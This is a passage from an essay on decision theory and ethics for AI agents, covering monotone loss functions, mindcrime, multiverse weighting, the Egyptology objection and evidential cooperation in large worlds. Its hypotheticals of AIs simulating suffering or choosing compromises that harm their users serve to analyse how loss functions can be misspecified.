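This is a reason not to run the program, though other benefits could outweigh it. If running it would bring someone else a benefit of 0.5, the engineer should still refuse. If the probability of sentience were below 0.1, she should run it for the same benefit.

On the monotone view, there is no reason against running the program, because even if it is a mind, adding it can't make the world worse. The benefit of 0.5 is therefore enough to justify running it, and would still be enough if the probability of sentience rose from 0.2 to 1.

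The two views can even respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. Suppose that, if the program is a mind, it is equally likely to live a life like R's or one like G's, and let *p* be the probability that it is a mind. For the total utilitarian, running it has an expected value of

*p* × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5) = −*p*

The monotone agent gains 3 if the life turns out like G's and nothing if it turns out like R's, so its expected gain is 1.5*p*. Stronger evidence of sentience makes the total utilitarian more reluctant to run the program and the monotone agent more eager. A precautionary rule such as "treat possible minds as if they were minds" would lead them to opposite decisions.

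The calculation assumes that an agent can assign a probability to a program's being a mind. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the agent starts with a fixed loss function, which already determines how much each computation matters. Doubt about whether a program is sentient is therefore doubt about the loss function, which they left for future work. On Oesterheld's approach, the 0.2 would instead mean that the program is a being whose preferences have a fifth of the usual weight. It would definitely contribute −1, rather than having a one-in-five chance of contributing −5. An agent that maximises expected value will treat the two cases alike, but one that plans for the worst case may treat them differently.

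### Suffering inside an agent's own reasoning

An AI predicting what a person would do may simulate the person in such detail that the simulation is itself a mind. If that mind suffers, the AI has caused suffering just by making the prediction. Writers on AI safety call this *mindcrime*. In 2025, Ogren claimed that physicalist agents avoid the problem by default.

His reason is that a physicalist agent doesn't care where a computation runs, except where this affects which other computations run. A person in pain matters equally whether the computation runs in a human brain, in a supercomputer under Siberia or in the agent's own reasoning. The agent therefore doesn't tend to overlook what happens in its own reasoning. If it needs to know something about a person whose full simulation would involve suffering, it can narrow down the answer with rough methods and stop before computing the whole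 life.

Suppose an AI is advising a doctor. A rule of thumb would improve its advice by 0.6 units. A complete simulation of the patient would improve it by 1 unit, but would run R for the first time anywhere, which adds a loss of 5 units. With the original losses, the simulation has a net value of −4, so the AI uses the rule of thumb.

This works only if the loss function isn't monotone. A monotone agent also treats R the same way in its own reasoning as anywhere else, but running R can't increase its loss anywhere. The simulation is then worth at least 1 unit and the rule of thumb 0.6, so the AI simulates the century of pain to get slightly better advice. Caring equally about every location protects the simulated patient only if the agent already counts her existence as a loss. The 2021 theory doesn't allow an agent to count it that way, and the 2025 revision allows it but doesn't require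 it.

Even an agent with the right loss function has no reason to avoid simulating suffering that has already occurred. Since α doesn't record how often a program runs, the agent could reconstruct the life of a historical torture victim in perfect detail, any number of times, without increasing its loss. It would have a reason to avoid this only if the reconstruction differed from the original.

Incomplete simulations are another weak point, because an agent could simulate the whole century except for the last second. R's full result would then be undetermined, so the world would not count as running R, but it would run a shorter program that is almost as painful. To write a loss function that covers such cases, the designer would have to decide how much of a life a simulation can contain before it counts as someone suffering.

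Ogren also acknowledges that fear of mindcrime may prevent an agent from learning. He suggests that the designer may have to make the agent unconcerned about mindcrime on a single trusted computer. But the agent would presumably run most of its simulations on that computer, so the exemption could permit much of the suffering that the designer wanted the loss function to prevent.

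## How to rank outcomes when other universes count

If repeating a computation that contains suffering adds no harm once it has run somewhere, the engineer's best choice can depend on universes she will never see. To account for them, she needs preferences over everything that exists or might exist, not only over her own universe.

### Preferences over every world at once

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed an agent with preferences of this kind. Dai treats a universe as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, much as an accounting program calls a routine for rounding numbers. Once the agent chooses an output, every program that calls the procedure with the same input continues from that output. So does every program containing a different procedure that always gives the same outputs.

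The agent starts with a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂ and so on. It has a utility function over lists of histories, in which E₁ is everything that happens when P₁ runs, E₂ is everything that happens when P₂ runs, and so on. It then chooses the output *Y* that maximises

Σ P*ʏ*(E₁, E₂, …) · *U*(E₁, E₂, …)

where P*ʏ* is the probability of a list of histories if the agent outputs *Y*. The agent needs probabilities because it can't work out how every program will go. Dai leaves open how it should form them, and also how to translate somebody's wishes about the physical world into wishes about programs.

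*U* can be any function, so the agent can rank a list of empty histories anywhere. A simpler case arises when its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others. The utility function then splits into a sum,

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁(E₁) + *w*₂*u*₂(E₂) + …

with a weight and a utility function for each program. Preferences like these are *separable*.

In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent is asked for the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and ignores the tails case will keep its $100. Dai's agent still gives each case a weight of one half after seeing heads. If the predictor is reliable, paying gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 and refusing gives 100, so the agent pays. The calculation is the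 same whether the tails world exists elsewhere or only could have existed.

### What the weights could mean

A second post by Dai, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four interpretations of these weights. The most familiar is that only one world is real and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. But it seems arbitrary that one world should be real and the rest not, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would have been extremely lucky to get one with life in it. Another interpretation is that every possible world is real and the weights express beliefs about which one we are in. Before observing anything, we have no reason to favour one world over another, but if there are infinitely many worlds, the weights can't all be equal, because they would add up to either zero or infinity. A third interpretation is that some worlds are more real than others, but it seems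 arbitrary which ones are.

Dai leans towards the fourth, in which every possible world is real and a weight expresses how much the agent cares about that world. These weights are arbitrary too, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values but not to arbitrary beliefs. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the first post of a later series that builds partly on Dai, also argues that the usual definitions of probability don't work.

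A commenter on the post asked what would then stop people from caring only about worlds where everything goes their way. The reply was that people don't have such preferences. Someone shown a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real would presumably not spend all their money on lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter called this a good point and promised to think about it.

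The reply describes what people care about but doesn't show that they would be wrong to care about something else. An engineer who gives every universe containing R a weight of zero is as coherent as the callous agent who gives R a utility of −0.1. Even moderate weights are harder to defend as degrees of caring than as probabilities. If the engineer thinks two universes are both real and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, she counts a victim in the second as less than half as important as an identical victim in the first. A probability of 0.3 would express only doubt about whether the victim exists.

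### Three rules for two universes

Suppose the engineer controls universe 1, which has a weight of 0.7, while universe 2, which has a weight of 0.3, runs R whatever she does. In universe 1, she can run either nothing or both R and G. As before, the utilities are −5 for R, 3 for G, −2 for both and 0 for neither.

A weighted sum multiplies each universe's utility by its weight and adds the results. The *somewhere rule* (my term) ignores the weights and depends only on which lives run in at least one universe. The *best-off rule* uses only the best life that runs anywhere, as Kosoy and Appel's loss for a selfish agent does.

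| Rule | Run nothing | Run both lives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5 | 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.9 | nothing |
| Somewhere rule | R runs: −5 | R and G run: −2 | both |
| Best-off rule | R is the best life: −5 | G is the best life: 3 | both |

With the weighted sum, a second century of pain lowers the total again. With the somewhere rule, it makes no difference because R already runs in universe 2, so the engineer gets the benefit of G while the pain that comes with it adds nothing to the count. With the best-off rule, R stops mattering as soon as anyone in any universe has a better life.

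The difference appears when we change what universe 2 contains. The figures below are the gain from running both lives in universe 1 rather than running nothing there.

| Universe 2 runs | Weighted sum | Somewhere rule | Best-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1.4 | −2 | 3 |
| R | −1.4 | 3 | 8 |
| G | −1.4 | −5 | 0 |
| both | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for the weighted sum never changes, because universe 2 contributes the same amount to both options and cancels out. This property is called separability, and the other two rules lack it. Under the somewhere rule, the engineer should run nothing, run both or not care, depending on a universe she can't affect. The best-off rule never favours running nothing, but it makes her indifferent once G runs elsewhere.

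Under the somewhere rule, it also matters whether universe 2 exists or is merely possible. If the engineer thinks that exactly one of the two universes is real, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, she applies the rule to each case and averages the results. This gives −1.5 and −2.9, as with the weighted sum, so she runs nothing. If she becomes convinced that both are real, she runs both lives. In the 2025 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent with these losses would behave the same way, because two universes in one hypothesis share a single α, while the agent averages over separate hypotheses. Its decision about a century of agony could therefore depend on whether it thinks a distant universe exists alongside its own or is only an alternative to it.

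Real suffering is worse than possible suffering, so one could answer that existence ought to matter. But both options contain the same real victim in universe 2. Learning that she is real makes them both worse than the engineer had hoped, and it is hard to see why it should make a second victim acceptable.

### A proof from quantum mechanics

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight given by the physics. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* describes an attempt by David Deutsch and David Wallace to prove that rational agents who expect their world to split will maximise the weighted average of utility across the branches. If the proof works, these agents must use the weighted average even though every branch is real.

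The same post objects that the proof rests on a misconception about human values inherited from Savage. The proof can be resisted, because someone who believes that all the branches are real can have preferences about the pattern they form, unlike someone who believes in only one outcome. They might want at least one branch to contain a good life and care much less about how many do. This preference isn't separable, but it doesn't look irrational.

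### The Egyptology objection

Derek Parfit objected to average utilitarianism in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On that view, a new child improves the world only by raising the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could be relevant to that decision. Treutlein (2023) makes the same distinction for other universes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, noting that total utilitarians have separable preferences, while average utilitarians who care about average well-being across all universes do not.

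The somewhere rule is even more vulnerable than the average. A single Egyptian hardly changes the average of everyone who has ever lived. But under the somewhere rule, if one Egyptian lived exactly the life R, running R again adds nothing to the total, so the engineer should run both lives, even though somebody would then spend a century in pain. If the Egyptian's life differed from R only in the colour of a cup, it was a different program. The total is then −5 for the Egyptian's life alone and −7 for all three lives, so she should run nothing.

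The problem becomes rarer but remains if, as one reply goes, nobody could ever find out about the cup. An agent may still have theoretical reasons to think that every life runs somewhere, and anyone who believes in an infinite universe has such reasons.

I think the best reply to the Egyptology objection is that remote facts do rightly settle some local choices. A librarian deciding whether to throw away a damaged book will want to know whether another library has a copy, even if that library is a thousand miles away and nobody here will ever visit it. People think the same way about the last members of a species. Anyone who values variety, as MacAskill does, can say that lives are a little like this, and that the objection rests on the assumption that they are not.

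The reply has some force for G but very little for R, because the librarian's reasoning depends on wanting the book to exist somewhere, and nobody wants R to exist anywhere. When a person is in pain, we want the pain to stop, and a copy of her in another universe doesn't stop it. An agent could therefore use a non-separable rule for good lives and add up the bad ones, though the theory would be less tidy.

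A separable agent evaluates each life independently of all the others, so it ends up summing welfare. If it does this without a critical level, it has to accept the repugnant conclusion. Average and variable-value theories give up separability partly to avoid this. The Egyptology objection shows that these theories have a strange implication, but the additive theory it is supposed to favour also has one.

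### When every computation runs somewhere

Dai suggests that a general decision theory should by default assume the Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Nobody can rule it out, and an agent might care about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically.

In such a multiverse R runs, G runs, and so does every life that differs from either only in the colour of a cup. The engineer can't add lives to the set that run somewhere or remove any from it, so all her options have the same value under the somewhere rule. They also have the same value under the best-off rule, because the best possible life runs whatever she chooses.

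This argument needs a small correction. Every program that calls the engineer's decision procedure gets the same answer, so if the procedure leaves the machine off, no universe contains a witness who sees that exact procedure start it. But a universe with a slightly different engineer presumably contains almost the same witness, and few agents would care about the difference.

Kosoy and Appel see this indifference as an advantage, since such hypotheses hardly affect the agent's choice, which then depends on its other hypotheses. They mention an exception, a loss function that depends on the agent's actions but not on its observations, but they consider it contrived. Their answer works as long as the agent takes some other hypothesis seriously. An agent that became certain of the Level IV multiverse would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

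If universe 1 has a weight of *w*, running both lives there lowers the weighted sum by 2*w*, however many other universes run R. Weights therefore give a reason not to run the lives there. The engineer can't affect whether R happens at all, but she can change the total weight of the universes where it does.

The usual proposal is to give simpler universes more weight. If a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, gets its input from coin tosses, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A universe is weighted by the probability of the program that specifies it, so one that takes 10 bits to specify gets four times the weight of one that takes 12. If the programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, even with infinitely many universes.

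Dai's objection is that the lengths depend on the machine. Suppose the engineer's decision procedure occurs in two universes, and that pressing a button starts R in the first and G in the second. On one machine the first universe takes 10 bits and the second takes 12, so pressing the button changes the weighted sum by

−5/1,024 + 3/4,096 = −17/4,096

On another machine the lengths are the other way round, and the change is

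−5/4,096 + 3/1,024 = 7/4,096

She should leave the button alone if she uses the first machine and press it if she uses the second. Nothing in mathematics determines which machine she should use. This is a serious problem if the weights are supposed to describe reality. If they are degrees of caring, she has to decide for herself, which is less mysterious but may not help her much.

She also needs to know how to weight minds inside a universe. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that a mind might count in proportion to the redundancy of its hardware, so that a mind running on transistors a thousand atoms wide would count like a thousand copies. R would then be ten times worse on a computer whose parts contain ten times as many atoms. Another suggestion was to weight minds by their power to influence the world, which would give a victim sealed in a computer almost no weight. The commenter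 admitted that both ideas have problems. Bostrom's argument that wider wires don't add a victim counts against the first.

### Totals without a value

Adding without weights fails in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people live lives like G and infinitely many live lives like R, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If there are only lives like R, the total is minus infinity, and one more century of pain doesn't change it. The separable rule then makes the engineer as indifferent as the somewhere rule did.

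Weights don't always solve this, because the utility of a universe can grow as fast as its weight shrinks. For example, if the *n*th universe has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ lives like G, each universe contributes 3 to the sum, so the sum is infinite. Much worse cases are easy to construct, since a very short program can specify an enormous population.

The total can also depend on the order of addition. Suppose the *n*th universe contributes +1/*n* when *n* is odd and −1/*n* when *n* is even. Adding the terms in order, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, gives about 0.69. Taking two positive terms for every negative one, 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, gives about 1.04, and other arrangements can give any total, including a negative one. The days of a life are ordered in time, but unconnected universes have no such order, so the engineer couldn't say whether such a collection is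 better than nothing.

An agent may not need the total value across all universes to make a choice. If pressing a button affects only universe 1, she can ignore the others and add up the differences her choice makes, which come to −2*w*. Separability helps most here, because it lets her compare two options even when neither has a value. This doesn't always work for an agent like Dai's, whose decision procedure may be a subroutine of infinitely many programs. The differences then form an infinite sum, which may not have a value either.

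The other remedy is to limit how good or bad any universe can be. If every universe has a utility between −10 and 10, and the weights add up to at most 1, the weighted sum always exists and lies between −10 and 10. But in a universe with so many victims that its utility is already −9.99, one more can subtract at most 0.01. Matolcsi's argument about hidden copies relied on this kind of discount. The Egyptology objection also applies again, because the ancient Egyptians lived in our universe. If adding a victim always lowers a universe's utility, however slightly, the engineer will still prefer not to add one when everything else is equal. But how much she would give up to prevent it depends on how much the ancient Egyptians suffered.

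### A world each for Alice and Bob

In a footnote to their post, Kosoy and Appel explain why an AI with a monotone loss and several users might create disconnected worlds. As a compromise between the users, the AI might give each of them a separate world. It would consider this an excellent solution, but the solution might be much worse than the AI thinks, because one user's world could be full of things that another finds atrocious.

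Here is an example of the mistake, using numbers that are not theirs. In a single shared world, Alice and Bob would each get a utility of 1. If each has a separate world, Bob values his own at 3 and Alice's at −5. An AI that judges the result for Bob by the best world in it will record 3 and choose separate worlds. Bob adds the two values and gets −2, so he would much rather share. If Alice feels the same way about Bob's world, the AI has chosen a compromise that both consider worse than sharing a world or having no world at all.

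Bob can object to separate worlds even though he will never see Alice's and nothing in it can reach him, because his preferences are about what happens there, as the engineer's are about the second universe. With a weighted sum, he could come to accept the arrangement by caring less about Alice's world. If he gives her world a weight of *w* and his own the rest, separate worlds are worth 3(1 − *w*) − 5*w* to him, which is at least 1 only when *w* is no more than a quarter. The AI can't choose *w* for him, so it has to learn how much he cares about places he will never visit, as well as what he wants for his own world.

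### The values of agents elsewhere

The AI in this example knows both its users. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that people should also take account of what agents in other universes want, even though neither side can ever contact the other.

He starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike each receive a letter and must choose whether to cooperate or defect without talking to one another. Cooperating gives each of the others $2, and defecting gives the player $5. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the others do, but all twenty get $38 each if everyone cooperates and only $5 each if everyone defects. Players who know that the others think as they do can treat their own choice as evidence about everyone's, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter called this idea *superrationality*.

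A large enough universe would contain agents who reason as we do but want different things. Oesterheld describes somebody who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can gain 1 unit by her own standards, or she can provide 100 units to distant agents by setting up a happy society that produces art and science. Far away, an art lover whose world is already full of interesting things could easily relieve the suffering around her. If their decisions are correlated, each does better by helping the other. Oesterheld concludes that everyone who cooperates in this way should maximise the same weighted sum of all their utility functions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* describes the result as a division of labour, in which people work where they have a comparative advantage, and notes that it requires moral concern about what happens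 elsewhere in the multiverse.

Treutlein turns the idea into a formal model. When preferences are separable and there are very many agents, what an agent does in its own universe makes almost no difference to its expected utility. It gains from a compromise if

(chance that another agent has different values) × (gain from that agent's help)

is at least as large as

(chance that another agent has the same values) × (loss from that agent's compromising).

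An agent deciding whether to compromise has to count the losses from like-minded agents elsewhere, because they will compromise as well. In Oesterheld's example, with two kinds of agent who can each give up 1 unit to provide 100 to the other kind, compromise is worthwhile if at least one agent in 101 has the other values. Such favourable returns may be unusual. In one of Treutlein's examples, where the benefit of resources grows with their square root, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the agent's belief that others have different values. Treutlein also shows that some compromises are unstable, because a group of agents could do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves.

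A negative utilitarian and Kosoy and Appel's 2021 agent disagree completely about whether suffering is worse than nothing, but in the four worlds they can make a trade that benefits both and requires neither to give anything up. The negative utilitarian is indifferent between the empty world and a painless G, so she gives up nothing by running G, which improves matters by 3 for the agent. The agent, with the losses it acts on, is indifferent between the empty world and R, so it gives up nothing by leaving R off, which improves matters by 5 for her.

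DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, objects that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a suffering reducer who compromises learns mostly that other suffering reducers are compromising too, and gets little in return. In the 100-to-1 example, with equal numbers of each kind and perfect correlation among the like-minded, the trade is still worthwhile if the correlation with the others is at least 1%. If the recipient gains only twice what the giver gives up, the correlation has to be at least 50%. The objection therefore rules out most ordinary compromises, but not those where the gain is far larger than the sacrifice.

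The free trade between the negative utilitarian and the 2021 agent works with any positive correlation between their decisions, however small, but it is less clear that such a correlation exists. The two agents differ in how they make decisions as well as in what they want. One of them plans for the worst case and need not be superrational.

A bigger obstacle is that we don't know what our distant counterparts value. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that we are so clueless about this that we are more likely to harm our own aims than to gain from trade, though it carries a warning that it doesn't necessarily reflect its author's current views. Running G helps an agent with the 2021 losses but slightly harms a critical-level utilitarian whose critical level is 4, and nobody knows which is more common in other universes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published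 Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that this kind of cooperation is not currently one of its research priorities.
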